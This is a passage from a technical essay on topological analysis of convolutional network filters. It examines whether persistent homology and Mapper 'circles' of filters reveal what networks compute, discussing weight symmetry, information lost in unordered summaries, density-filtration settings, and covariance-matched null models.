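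*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that even these features divide up something continuous. Its method describes responses with blocks of several directions instead of single directions, and one 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turns through 360°, the block's output traces a closed path. Fel and colleagues split this path into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in total.

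These waves have a close connection with the weight rule. A circulant matrix never mixes waves of different frequencies, and only rescales or shifts each one. With the invented weights from the four-unit example:

- (1, 0, −1, 0), which repeats once per turn, becomes (6, 0, −6, 0).
- (1, −1, 1, −1), which repeats twice, becomes (4, −4, 4, −4).
- (1, 1, 1, 1), which is the same at every orientation, becomes (0, 0, 0, 0).

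So if the weights between two curve families obey the rule exactly, the once-per-turn wave in the earlier family can contribute only to the once-per-turn wave in the later one, until the ReLU mixes waves of different frequencies. Fel and colleagues studied responses, so no one has yet tested whether the weights keep these frequencies separate.

### Measuring weight symmetry across whole networks

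Most of the evidence for rotating weights comes from people looking at selected grids in InceptionV1. Recent measures of equivariance, such as those by Lin and colleagues and by Schlesinger and colleagues, use a layer's responses instead of its weights.

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, did measure weights, in many networks. They averaged all the spatial filters in a layer into one mean grid K, scaled it to length 1, and compared it with its rotations and reflections:

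S(K) = 1 − (1/14) · Σ_T ‖T(K) − K‖

The sum covers the seven rotations and reflections of a square, not counting the identity, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. A bullseye scores 1 because none of the seven changes it. A 3 × 3 vertical edge, with every row proportional to −1, 0, 1, scores about 0.31.

In VGG16 and Inception-v3, the mean grids of the inner layers were highly symmetric, while the first layer's was less so. VGG16 with random weights lacked this symmetry, so training produces it. The symmetry also depends on the task, since a VGG16 trained to count heads developed much less of it than the ImageNet classifier. In ResNet-18, the symmetry score dropped sharply at layers that move their filters two positions at a time. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute this to the zeros added around the image, which at those layers affect only the top and left sides.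 Some asymmetry in trained weights therefore comes from the layer's arithmetic rather than the images.

These results are consistent with the weight rule but do not test it. If every family in a layer is complete and its grids rotate as the rule requires, the layer's mean grid is symmetric under rotation because the rotated copies balance out. But the mean can be symmetric without the rule. Randomly reassigning the layer's spatial filters to different pairs of units would change neither the mean grid nor a barcode of the filter population, even though it would destroy any relation between a filter and the orientations of the units it connects.

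A direct test would compare W(T(a) → T(b)) with the rotated grid R · W(a → b) for every family in a network, but no published study appears to have done this. The test requires knowing which unit is the rotated copy of which, and researchers have mostly worked that out by hand. The channel matching that Bruintjes and colleagues used could automate part of that work.

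## What a summary of the filter set leaves out about function

Randomly reassigning a layer's spatial filters to different pairs of units would leave its barcode and Mapper graph unchanged, but the layer would compute something else. The general argument is:

1. A barcode or Mapper graph depends only on the unordered set of spatial filters.
2. What a layer computes also depends on which input channel each filter reads and which unit it feeds.
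3. Two layers can therefore have identical barcodes and Mapper graphs and still compute different things.

The methods leave out the filters' labels, such as the colour channel each filter applies to. A barcode depends only on the distances between points. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson built their Mapper graphs from principal components, bins and clusters, all derived from each filter's nine weights. Researchers can restore some labels, as these two did when they analysed the red, green and blue filters separately, but most of the published shapes come from pools of unlabelled filters.

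### Four filters, six different layers

A small example illustrates the second premise. An early layer has two units, one that copies the red light in an image and one that copies the green. The next layer has two units, A and B, which each read both channels, so it contains four 3 × 3 filters:

- Right: every row is −1, 0, 1.
- Left: every row is 1, 0, −1.
- Up: the top row is all 1, the middle row all 0 and the bottom row all −1.
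- Down: the reverse of Up.

These filters lie a quarter turn apart on the primary circle. When each filter is rescaled to length 1, neighbours are 1.414 apart and opposites are 2 apart, so the barcode has one loop, lasting from 1.414 to 2.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the filters to the four connections, and all of them have this barcode. Some differ only in how the units are labelled. If A and B swap places and the next layer's weights swap to match, the network computes the same function. The same is true of the two early units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this reordering of units among the standard ways to change a network's weights without changing its output. The two swaps divide the 24 arrangements into groups of four equivalent ones, so 24 / 4 = 6 arrangements remain that differ by more than relabelling.

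To compare these six, we can relabel the units until Right connects red to A. The test image has three rows and three columns. Red light has brightness 1 in the right column, green light has brightness 1 in the left column and the top middle pixel, and everything else is 0. At the centre of the image, the filters give these values before the layer adds them up:

| | Right | Left | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
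| On red | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| On green | −3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

With the layer's constants set to zero, the outputs after the ReLU are:

| A: red, green | B: red, green | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, Left | Up, Down | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 − 1, so 0 |
| Right, Left | Down, Up | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, Up | Left, Down | 3 + 1 = 4 | −3 − 1, so 0 |
| Right, Up | Down, Left | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
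| Right, Down | Left, Up | 3 − 1 = 2 | −3 + 1, so 0 |
| Right, Down | Up, Left | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

No two of the six pairs of outputs are the same, even if we ignore which unit is called A. The units also detect different features. With Right on red and Left on green, A responds where red increases to the right and green decreases, so it detects a contrast between colours. If the right column is yellow (equal red and green light) and the rest of the image is black, A receives 3 − 3 = 0. With Right on red and Up on green, A receives 3 from the same image.

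If m input channels connect to n units through filters that are all different, those filters can be arranged in (mn)! / (m! n!) ways, counting arrangements as the same if they differ only in how the channels and units are labelled. For the 2,048 filters that connect 64 channels to 32 units, this is more than 10^5,700.

The circle and diverging-line detectors in InceptionV1 are a similar case. In an idealised version, both use the same set of grids and differ only in which line-like unit each grid applies to.

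### Evidence from rearranged weights

Experiments on whole networks support the second premise, although most of them rearrange single weights rather than complete filters. In *Train-by-Reconnect*, Qiu and Suda (2020) trained convolutional networks from random weights in the usual way, but at regular intervals they restored each unit's original values, rearranged to match the ranking of the trained weights. The final weights were therefore the initial values in a new order. One such network misclassified about 0.24% of the MNIST test images, slightly fewer than the same network with ordinary training. So the order of a unit's weights can hold nearly everything the network has learned. However, reordering single weights also changes the filters, so the filter populations of these networks did not stay the same.

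A theorem in Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024), *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, avoids this problem because each connection in the network is a single number. The network turns one number into another through a layer of ReLU units. Its output weights are a fixed set of equally spaced values, and only their order can change. A wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as desired. In this setting, the unordered set of weights places almost no limit on what the network computes.

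In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained heavily pruned networks for 500 or 2,000 iterations, shuffled the weights within each layer, and continued training. The networks then did no better than if they had restarted from their original random weights. Shuffling only within filters did slightly less damage, but it also changed the weights by a smaller amount, which may explain the difference.

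Networks trained on different tasks can also have very similar filters. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, calculated the main patterns by which the spatial filters vary within each layer of VGG networks. From the second layer onwards, the patterns were nearly the same at every depth and for three image collections, and only slightly distorted in a network trained on random labels. The strength of each pattern varied between layers, so the filter populations were not identical. Still, Guth and Ménard conclude that most of the learning happens in how a network combines channels, which an unordered set of filters leaves out.

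### What else the summaries discard

Preparing the filters for analysis removes more information. Subtracting the mean turns a 3×3 filter with rows 0, 1, 2 into one with rows −1, 0, 1. On a uniform patch of brightness 1, the original gives 9 and the centred version gives 0. The original responds to brightness as well as to edges, but after centring, the analysis treats both filters as the same point.

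Rescaling every filter to length 1 removes its strength. Suppose A applies Right to red and Left to green, but the green filter is only a hundredth as strong. At the yellow edge, A now receives 3 − 0.03 = 2.97 instead of 0, so it detects red edges, yet the point cloud is unchanged. Researchers who study circuits rely on filter strength. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) generally begin with the largest weights into a unit, though they warn that the many small ones may also matter.

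Some of this rescaling is harmless. A ReLU unit computes the same thing if we double its incoming weights and its constant and halve its outgoing weights, as Zhao and colleagues explain. But this change doubles every filter in a kernel together, whereas the topological studies rescale each filter separately. A layer with 64 input channels and 32 units has 2,048 filter strengths, but the harmless changes involve at most 96 independent factors, one for each channel and one for each unit.

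A density filtration then discards most of the filters. For the second layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the barcodes used only the densest 10%, or about 6 of the 64 filters in each kernel on average. A unit's behaviour depends on all 64, and a rare filter can be essential to it.

The analysis also leaves out the constant that each unit adds before the ReLU. In the first arrangement above, a constant of −6 would set A's output to zero on the test image. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) gave a network with 32,000 hidden units one fixed set of random weights and trained only the constants. With a different set of constants for each task, the network learned seven image classification tasks, and on most of them it performed about as well as a fully trained network. The network was not convolutional, but the result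 shows that even a complete, labelled list of weights need not determine a network's function.

### One function, many filter populations

Networks with different filter populations can also compute the same function. Reordering the units does not change the population, and setting each filter's length to 1 removes the effect of the rescaling described by Zhao and colleagues. Other changes that preserve the function do alter the normalised point cloud.

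*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies several ways to change a network with one hidden layer without changing its output. One is to add units whose effects cancel, such as two units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. Together they contribute nothing to the output, whatever their incoming weights are. Another is to replace a unit with several copies and divide its outgoing weights among them.

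Both changes also work in a convolutional layer, provided nothing between it and the next layer mixes the channels. We could take a first layer whose filters form no circle and add cancelling pairs of edge filters at every orientation. With enough copies, these filters would survive a density filtration and produce a clear loop without changing the network's output for any image. So a prominent circle does not have to contribute to the output.

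Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, and Theiss and colleagues rule it out by considering only the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that compute the same function. This condition removes units that contribute nothing and, under some further assumptions, leaves only one possible pattern of similarities between the hidden responses to different images. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, similarly find that two-layer linear networks can generally compute the same function with many different internal representations, but that these can vary much less if the network must tolerate noise in its weights.

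Requiring the smallest possible sum of squared weights still does not determine the density of the filters. A ReLU unit can be replaced with four copies, each with half the original incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias. Each copy contributes a quarter of the original output and a quarter of the original sum of squares, so both totals stay the same, but the cloud of filters has four points instead of one. This is a problem for the idea that the densest filters are the most important to the network, because a filter may be common only because it is divided among many units.

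### Four claims about a circle of filters

Discussions of these circles can easily run together four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The filters form a loop. | A long bar for β₁, compared with a null model |
| Position on the loop corresponds to orientation. | The patterns of the filters around the loop |
| The units detect orientation. | The units' responses to rotated images, or a calculation from their complete kernels |
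| A circuit uses orientation. | The weights from these units to later ones, or experiments that change them |

The barcode supports only the claim that a loop exists, not that the loop runs through orientations. If we shuffle the nine positions of the grid in the same way for every filter, the distances between filters don't change, so the barcode stays the same, but hardly any of the filters still look like edges. Right, for example, could then have rows 0, 1, −1, then 1, −1, 0, then −1, 0, 1. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (Beers, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) studies which point clouds share a barcode. It identifies conditions under which a barcode determines a cloud up to changes that preserve every distance, which is the most a barcode can determine.

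A Mapper graph would also keep its shape after the shuffle, but the averaged patches beside it would look scrambled. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson identified the primary circle by looking at the averaged patches. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) describes connecting a topological feature to a recognisable structure in the system as a general open problem. The connection is easier to make for spatial filters than for most data, because each point on the loop is a small picture.

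### Filters that read pixels and filters that read features

In the first layer of a network that reads grey images, one can go from filters to units by calculation. Each kernel there is a single spatial filter. If its pattern is x cos θ + y sin θ and the image is a gradient of the same form at angle φ, the filter's response is

6 cos(θ − φ).

The response is largest when the angles match and falls steadily as the image turns. A full circle of these filters therefore gives units that respond one after another, unless their constants prevent them from responding. The rearrangement argument also has little force here, because with only one input channel, rearranging the filters only changes the order of the units, as long as their constants and outgoing weights move with them. So the circle in the first layer of the MNIST networks is good evidence that the units detect edges at different orientations.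 The later layers still determine whether and how the network uses those responses.

With colour images, what even a first-layer unit detects depends on which filters belong together, because each unit adds the responses of three filters. If all three lie on the primary circle at the same angle, the unit responds strongly to a grey gradient in that direction. If they lie on the circle at 0°, 120° and 240°, their responses to a grey gradient of any orientation add up to zero.

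In deeper layers, what a filter detects also depends on the unit that provides its input. The same left-to-right filter could compare textures at neighbouring positions in one connection and dog heads in another, but it would be the same point in the cloud in both cases.

Voss and colleagues compare understanding deeper weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program. One first has to find out what the stored values stand for, which in a network means identifying what the input and output units detect. Guth and Ménard make a similar distinction mathematically. Pixels give the first layer the same coordinates in every network, but the coordinates of deeper layers depend on the units of the layer before, which differ between networks with different random starting weights.

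A circle in a deep layer of VGG16 shows that the layer compares responses at neighbouring positions in many directions. The layer may also contain units that detect edges in the image, but the circle would look the same if its filters responded to textures or parts of animals.

### Common patterns as a guide to further study

A defender of the topological approach can accept all of this and reply that nobody expects a summary to determine what it summarises. It can still suggest where to look, as a map of a city's most common buildings might for someone studying how the city works. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson similarly say they want a simple, understandable model of the "most frequently occurring motifs". On this view, a circle suggests that a layer contains families of rotated features, and researchers can then examine the units and the weights between them.

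There is also evidence that properties of a population can capture much of what a network does. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) worked with CIFAR-10 classifiers whose spatial filters are fixed in advance, so that training changes only how each layer combines its channels. They measured the covariance of the learned weights across the units in each layer, then replaced those weights with new random ones drawn with the same covariance. Wide enough networks rebuilt this way classified images about as accurately as the trained ones.

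But each point in this study is a unit's whole list of weights, including which weight belongs to which input channel. Because every new network has different units, Guth and colleagues also rotate each layer's weights to fit the previous layer's responses. Their result suggests that one can often ignore the identities of individual units, but it gives no reason to think that one can separate a unit's filters from one another. In the example with four filters, the unordered set of kernels would determine the layer up to the order of A and B, while the unordered set of spatial filters leaves six possibilities.

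One could apply topology to whole kernels instead, but a second layer with 32 units would supply only 32 points, each with 576 coordinates. Combining kernels from many networks would supply more points, but would first require matching the networks' input channels.

So the reply justifies using the circle to describe common filters and to suggest what to test next. It does not justify Carlsson's stronger claim that topology can explain, in broad outline, how a network carries out its computations. Justifying that claim requires restoring the labels. Mapper makes this possible because every node lists its member filters, and each filter's position in the weight tensor records the two units it connects. Researchers could check whether a filter's angle on the circle varies regularly with the orientations those units prefer, as it should if the weights rotate with the features.

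*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) already keeps this kind of link for networks' responses. It uses persistent homology to follow how clusters of responses merge, and connects each cluster to the labelled images in it. Athreya and Rosen argue that the usual numerical summaries of barcodes discard this connection. Their method tracks only clusters, so it would need to be extended to loops before it could do the same for a circle of filters.

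## How much of a circle comes from the method of analysis

Before computing a barcode, researchers subtract each filter's mean, rescale the filter to length 1 and discard the filters in sparse regions. The rescaling can create a hole that the original filters do not have. A cloud of points that is densest at its centre has no hole, but dividing each point by its distance from the centre moves all the points onto a sphere. If the cloud is much wider in two directions than in the others, most of the points land near a circle.

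### A circle from random numbers

Suppose each artificial filter is a mixture of fixed patterns, and the amount of each pattern is an independent random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Together, these filters form a Gaussian cloud. The variance of a pattern is the average square of its amount.

Centring leaves a 3 × 3 filter with eight independent directions. Let the x gradient and the y gradient, each scaled to length 1, have variance 1, and let the six remaining directions have variance 0.05. The average squared length of a filter is then

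2 × 1 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.3

Only 0.3 of this, about 13%, lies outside the plane of the two gradients. A filter that mixes only the two gradients lies exactly on the primary circle when rescaled, and most other filters lie fairly near it.

The share outside the plane varies from filter to filter. The probability that it is at most t is

(1 + 0.05 (1 − t) / t)^−3

so the median share is 16%, which puts the median filter 24° from the circle. A density filtration then removes the filters that are furthest away, because the rescaled cloud is densest on the circle. In a large sample, the densest 30% all lie within 18° of it. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson kept the same fraction of their MNIST filters.

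If the filters leave no large gaps along the circle, the stability theorem guarantees a loop in these points. An angle of 18° is a straight-line distance of about 0.31, so each end of the loop's bar is at most 0.61 from where it would be for a perfect circle. A perfect circle's bar has a lifetime of 1.73, so at least 0.5 remains, and usually more, since the theorem covers the worst case. A Mapper graph with the two gradients as its lenses would also show a loop, and the average patches around it would be edges that rotate step by step.

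Random numbers with suitable variances can therefore reproduce the main evidence for the primary circle. A circle in a trained layer still suggests that training has made the two gradients dominate, because untrained layers usually have no loop. Their weights are usually independent random numbers with equal variance, so all eight directions are equally strong and the rescaled filters spread evenly over the sphere. Researchers could detect this dominance from the variances alone, and Guth and Ménard measured closely related quantities in VGG networks. The x and y gradients must have equal variance if rotating every filter by a quarter turn leaves the population statistically unchanged, so their equal strength is not surprising.

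### Two clusters instead of a ring

If the variance of the y gradient falls from 1 to v, the rescaled cloud becomes 1/v^4 times as dense at the x gradient as at the y gradient. The exponent is half the number of dimensions, so a modest difference in variance causes a large difference in density. A strict density filtration then leaves two clusters, one around the x gradient and one around its negative, and the ring closes only when the filtration keeps enough points.

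| Variance of the y gradient | Density at the x gradient, relative to the y gradient | Share of filters needed to close the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 58% |

These shares are for an unlimited sample. A real sample needs somewhat more, because few filters lie where the ring is thinnest.

With a variance of 0.25, the same cloud can give a thin ring at p = 0.3 and two clusters at p = 0.1. The clusters are about 1.4 apart, so the barcode has two long bars for β₀ and none for β₁. A layer could therefore show no circle just because one gradient is stronger than the other, or because p is too small.

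### Why three circles are harder to produce

Each value of p sets a cut-off for the variance of a Gaussian cloud. If m directions have a variance above it, the densest part of the rescaled cloud has the same holes as a sphere in m-dimensional space. This is a pair of points for m = 1, a circle for m = 2, and the surface of a ball for m = 3. Larger values of m give higher-dimensional spheres, which have no loops. So a centred Gaussian can produce one loop, but it cannot produce five loops, a Klein bottle, or the five clusters in the first layer of the networks trained on grey photographs.

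Suppose filters of length 1 are spread evenly over the three circles. The x and y gradients each have variance 1/3, the x and y stripes each have variance 1/6, and the four patterns are uncorrelated. A Gaussian with these variances gives one loop under a strict filtration and none under a loose one. Its covariance, the full table of variances and correlations, records how much each pattern varies but not which patterns occur together. In the three-circle model, vertical edges mix with vertical lines but vertical lines never mix with horizontal lines, whereas the Gaussian includes both mixtures.

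Finding three circles is therefore more informative than finding one, but it doesn't rule out every simple explanation. Suppose filters are mixtures of just three patterns, with independent amounts drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. If the three variances are equal, a strict filtration leaves six clusters, a looser one leaves a sphere with eight gaps, which has seven loops, and a still looser one leaves the whole sphere. Finding several loops rules out a Gaussian, but identifying the three-circle model also requires the right number of loops and the right patches. For trained filters, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report the patches but not the number of loops.

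### The settings for density

Carlsson and Gabrielsson call density thresholding crucial, but it makes the result depend heavily on k and p, which vary between populations. The same k can have very different effects in two populations because it covers a different share of the points in each.

| Filters | Number before filtration | k | k as a share of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1 | 6,400 | 200 | 3.1% |
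| Colour CIFAR-10, layer 1, one circle | 11,520 | 200 | 1.7% |
| Colour CIFAR-10, layer 1, three circles | 11,520 | 100 | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, layer 2, many networks | 204,800 | 15 | 0.007% |
| Grey CIFAR-10, layer 2, one network | 2,048 | 75 | 3.7% |
| VGG16, layer 2 | 4,096 | 100 | 2.4% |
| VGG16, each of the last five layers | 262,144 | 100 | 0.04% |

In VGG16, k stays at 100 while the number of filters grows 64-fold. The filtration therefore measures density on a much finer scale in the deep layers than in the early ones. In image patches, a coarser scale showed only the primary circle, while a finer one revealed the secondary circles. The change in scale could likewise explain some of the apparent change from edges to more complex patches with depth. Increasing k in proportion to the number of filters would test this.

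Neither founding paper shows how its results change over a grid of values for k and p. If someone tries twenty settings and reports only the clearest loop, that loop will look more impressive than a typical one. A fair comparison would require running the same search on artificial data and keeping the clearest loop there too.

### Pooling networks

Pooling the filters of 100 networks fills gaps around the circle, which lengthens the loop's bar. More data would also sharpen the circle that a Gaussian produces, so a longer bar is not evidence against the Gaussian explanation.

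Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is. The 6,400 first-layer filters for MNIST come from 100 training runs of 64 filters each, and filters from the same network depend on one another. To estimate how much a bar would vary if the experiment were repeated, one should therefore resample whole networks rather than single filters. This is impossible for VGG16 because there is only one copy of the network.

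### Mapper with two lenses

The flat "carpets" in the Mapper graphs of early training come from the way Mapper bins the filters. Two lenses project the filters onto a plane, where the bins form a grid of overlapping squares. If the filters fill a disc in this plane, neighbouring squares share filters, so the graph is a sheet.

Carlsson and Gabrielsson looked for the circle in the crowded nodes of these sheets, but a rescaled Gaussian cloud would also give a sheet with a crowded ring. In the example with two variances of 1 and six of 0.05, the median filter lies 92% of the way from the centre of the disc to its edge. Only about 5% of the filters fall within half the radius, a region that covers a quarter of the disc's area. Crowded nodes around the edge of a sheet are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond two dominant directions.

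Other Mapper settings matter as well. *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* shows Mapper graphs in which features suddenly appear and disappear as the settings change. In *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms*, the test data lie on noisy concentric circles, and for some numbers of bins and amounts of overlap, the inner circle appears as a cluster with no loop. Over part of the range, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

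A stable Mapper graph can still have extra or misleading loops. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* compares stability, cluster quality and how well the graph preserves the data's shape, and finds that these goals often conflict. For a single lens, Carrière and Oudot can use the positions of the bins to calculate how stable each feature is.

Mapper is also limited in which graphs it can produce. When Alvarado and colleagues require the bins to be convex (without dents or holes), their construction for an arbitrary graph needs three lenses. With two lenses and no clustering step, some graphs are impossible. *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data* (2026) works out which graphs can occur when the settings are fixed and the data vary, and when the data are fixed and the settings vary. It finds that changing the settings can greatly affect the range of possible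 graphs. A ring is easy to produce with two lenses, so these limits do not make the published rings more convincing.

### Testing a loop against sampling noise

Any random set of points has some short-lived loops, so a significance test requires an estimate of how long accidental loops tend to last. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2022) proposes a general answer. It measures a bar by the ratio r of its end to its start instead of by its lifetime. This ratio does not change if we enlarge the whole set of points, and it stays small for large loops that consist of a few outliers.

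Their experiments suggest that the ratios of accidental loops follow nearly the same distribution, after one adjustment, for a wide variety of data. For the Vietoris–Rips complex, the probability that an accidental loop has a ratio of at least r is approximately

exp(−0.56 · log r / G)

where G is the geometric mean of log r over all the bars for loops in the barcode. Since a barcode contains many bars, they divide the significance threshold by the number of bars. Suppose there are 1,000 bars and G is 0.1. A loop then needs a ratio of about 5.8 to be significant at the 5% level. A loop of filters on a circle of radius 1 ends at about 1.73, so it would have to start at 0.3 or earlier.

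Bobrowski and Skraba ran the test 250 times at each sample size on the photographs that led to the three-circle model. One loop was always significant, and the number of significant loops approached five as the samples grew. The test sometimes missed one of the five, probably because the points along it are sparse and have large gaps between them. This is stronger evidence for the three-circle model of image patches than reading the bars by eye, but the test depends on conjectures that they have not proved. They also found two exceptions, both with unusually evenly spaced points. In another experiment, they cut a narrow strip out of a ring, which leaves no true loop, and the test often still found one.

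*Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) instead treats each whole barcode as one random result and tests the null hypothesis that two groups of barcodes come from the same distribution. With one barcode per network, this test would correctly treat networks, not filters, as the independent units.

The persistent entropy that Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues used cannot replace a test of this kind because it depends only on the relative lengths of the bars. A barcode with one short bar scores the same as a barcode with one long bar, provided both bars exceed the study's minimum length.

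Even a highly significant loop could come from a rescaled Gaussian, because every large enough sample from such a distribution contains the loop. Ruling out sampling noise therefore does not rule out covariance as the explanation.

### Matching the covariance

Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, tests directly for the effect of covariance. Researchers often treat groups of nodes in a Mapper graph as distinct types, such as subtypes of a disease. Topaz draws artificial data from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real data, puts both through the same analysis, and compares how much the groups' average values differ in the two datasets.

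Topaz applied this test to four published analyses, covering breast cancer, votes in the US Congress, basketball players and brain tumours. Once Topaz excluded groups with only one member, none of the four had groups that differed significantly more than those in the Gaussian copies. Three of these data sets had appeared significant in an earlier study, which used a weaker null model, a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Randomly reassigning the points to groups is also a weak null model. It makes nearly any result look significant, because Mapper forms its groups from nearby points.

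The same idea would work for filters, with the longest loop as the measurement:

1. Calculate the covariance of the centred filters before rescaling them.
2. Draw the same number of artificial filters from a Gaussian with this covariance.
3. Rescale the artificial filters, apply the same density filtration and compute the barcode.
4. Record the longest loop, and repeat the procedure a few hundred times.

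The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of copies and k is the number of copies whose longest loop is at least as long as the real one.

One of the main weaknesses Topaz found is that the test wrongly reported extra structure in 79.5% of trials when the data came from a single group with heavy tails. This would matter less here. The heavy-tailed data in that simulation amount to a Gaussian cloud in which a random factor stretches or shrinks each point, and rescaling every filter to length 1 removes this factor. Heavy tails in separate patterns, as in the Laplace example, would still be a problem.

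A negative result would also need careful interpretation. The groups in the voting data correspond to real political parties, yet the Gaussian copies usually had groups that differed even more. In Topaz's simulations, the test almost never detected two groups with different averages, because the difference between them had already increased the variance. Filters that lay exactly on the primary circle at evenly spaced orientations would have the same problem, because the matching Gaussian would have two equal variances and six of zero, and would give the same circle. A result no stronger than the null would therefore mean only that the loop adds nothing to the covariance, and the layer could still contain families of rotated features.

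No published study of convolutional filters appears to have compared its results with a covariance-matched null model. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report no null model or significance test for their barcodes. The omission is common, since only one of the ten Mapper studies that Topaz surveyed compared the structure of its graphs with any null model.

### Topology against simpler measurements

Another test of whether topology adds anything is whether it predicts something that simpler measurements do not. Gogulapati (2026) tried this in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* with 15 fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. Five networks learned from correct labels, five from labels shuffled once at the start, and five from labels reshuffled before every pass through the data. Each of five random seeds was used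 for one network per condition, so those three networks started with the same weights and saw the images in the same order.

Each point was a unit's full list of incoming weights, so these clouds are closer to sets of kernels than to sets of spatial filters. Gogulapati computed barcodes with and without rescaling the points to length 1, at 22 stages of training, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the training condition from measurements taken during the first five passes.

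| Measurements | Networks identified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | 9 of 15 | 60.0% |
| Conventional diagnostics | 10 of 15 | 66.7% |
| Both | 9 of 15 | 60.0% |

The conventional diagnostics included distances between points, the spread of the cloud in its main directions, the training loss and the size of the weight updates. Guessing would identify five networks on average. The results for topology and the diagnostics differ by one network, so the experiment does not show that either is better. It gives no sign that topology adds useful information, but the classifier had only 12 networks to learn from in each round, with 1,090 topological measurements of each.

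Rescaling reversed which networks appeared to have more loops in the fourth hidden layer at the end of training. With rescaling, the total loop lifetime was 6.03 for networks with fixed random labels and 4.62 for those with correct labels. Without it, the totals were 0.02 for random labels and 1.24 for correct ones. Someone who saw only one version could draw the wrong conclusion.

In the third hidden layer, which Gogulapati had selected for the main comparison, the rescaled clouds had more total loop lifetime with correct labels in all five seeds. The average over training was 4.36, against 2.74 for fixed random labels and 2.58 for changing ones. The difference is consistent within this experiment, but five seeds are too few for it to be significant at the 5% level with the test Gogulapati used. The test flips the signs of the five differences in every possible way, which gives 2⁵ = 32 patterns.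 Even when all five differences agree, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, or 0.4375 after correction for seven comparisons. At least nine seeds would be needed for any of the seven to reach significance after correction. Since five seeds could not have produced a significant result, the lack of one is not evidence that the conditions are the same.

Gogulapati did not test against a null model with matched geometry. The longer loops under correct labels could therefore come entirely from differences in the distances between units, the number of strong directions or the number of inactive units.

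## Does the shape of the filter set only repeat the statistics of the images?

Photographs and trained filters both contain a circle of edges, and the simplest explanation is that the circle in the filters comes from the training images. As *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) explains, a filter responds most strongly to patches that resemble it, and training produces filters that detect recurring patches, so the structure of the common patches should reappear in the filters. If this were the whole explanation, studying a network's filters would mostly be an indirect way of studying photographs.

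The images strongly influence the shape of the filter set, but the filters do not only repeat the images' statistics. The network's design and the length of training also affect which patterns dominate, and filters can come to emphasise patterns that are weak in the images.

### Four possible sources

The shape of a filter population could come from the images, the architecture, the training procedure or the task (for a classifier, the labels). To separate their effects, an experiment has to change one and hold the other three fixed.

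| Source | What to change | What should happen if this source matters |
|---|---|---|
| Images | the patterns in the images, such as the orientations of edges | the shape changes to match |
| Architecture | filter size, pooling or number of layers | the shape changes although the images are the same |
| Training procedure | starting weights, learning rate or number of iterations | the shape differs between runs or between stages of training |
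| Task | the labels | the same images with different labels give different shapes |

The architecture alone cannot produce the shape, because an untrained network has the same architecture but random filters. The architecture could still determine which filters the network learns in training. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* argues that it does, because oriented filters can together cover any possible input while each one stays local, which makes them useful to a convolutional network whatever the images contain. The paper's evidence is that three standard classifiers have such filters, but we would also expect to find them if the filters only repeated the statistics of the images.

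### Random labels and the first layer

The best evidence about the task comes from Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* They first calculate the principal components u₁, u₂, … of a dataset's patches, which are the main patterns by which the patches vary. A 3 × 3 colour patch has 27 of them. They then measure how strongly a layer's K kernels w₁, …, w_K respond to each pattern:

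e_i² = (1/K) · Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

The list of values e₁, e₂, … is the layer's energy profile. The table gives the correlations between profiles for VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, trained on three datasets. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces.

| First layers compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
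| Different numbers of channels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correct labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

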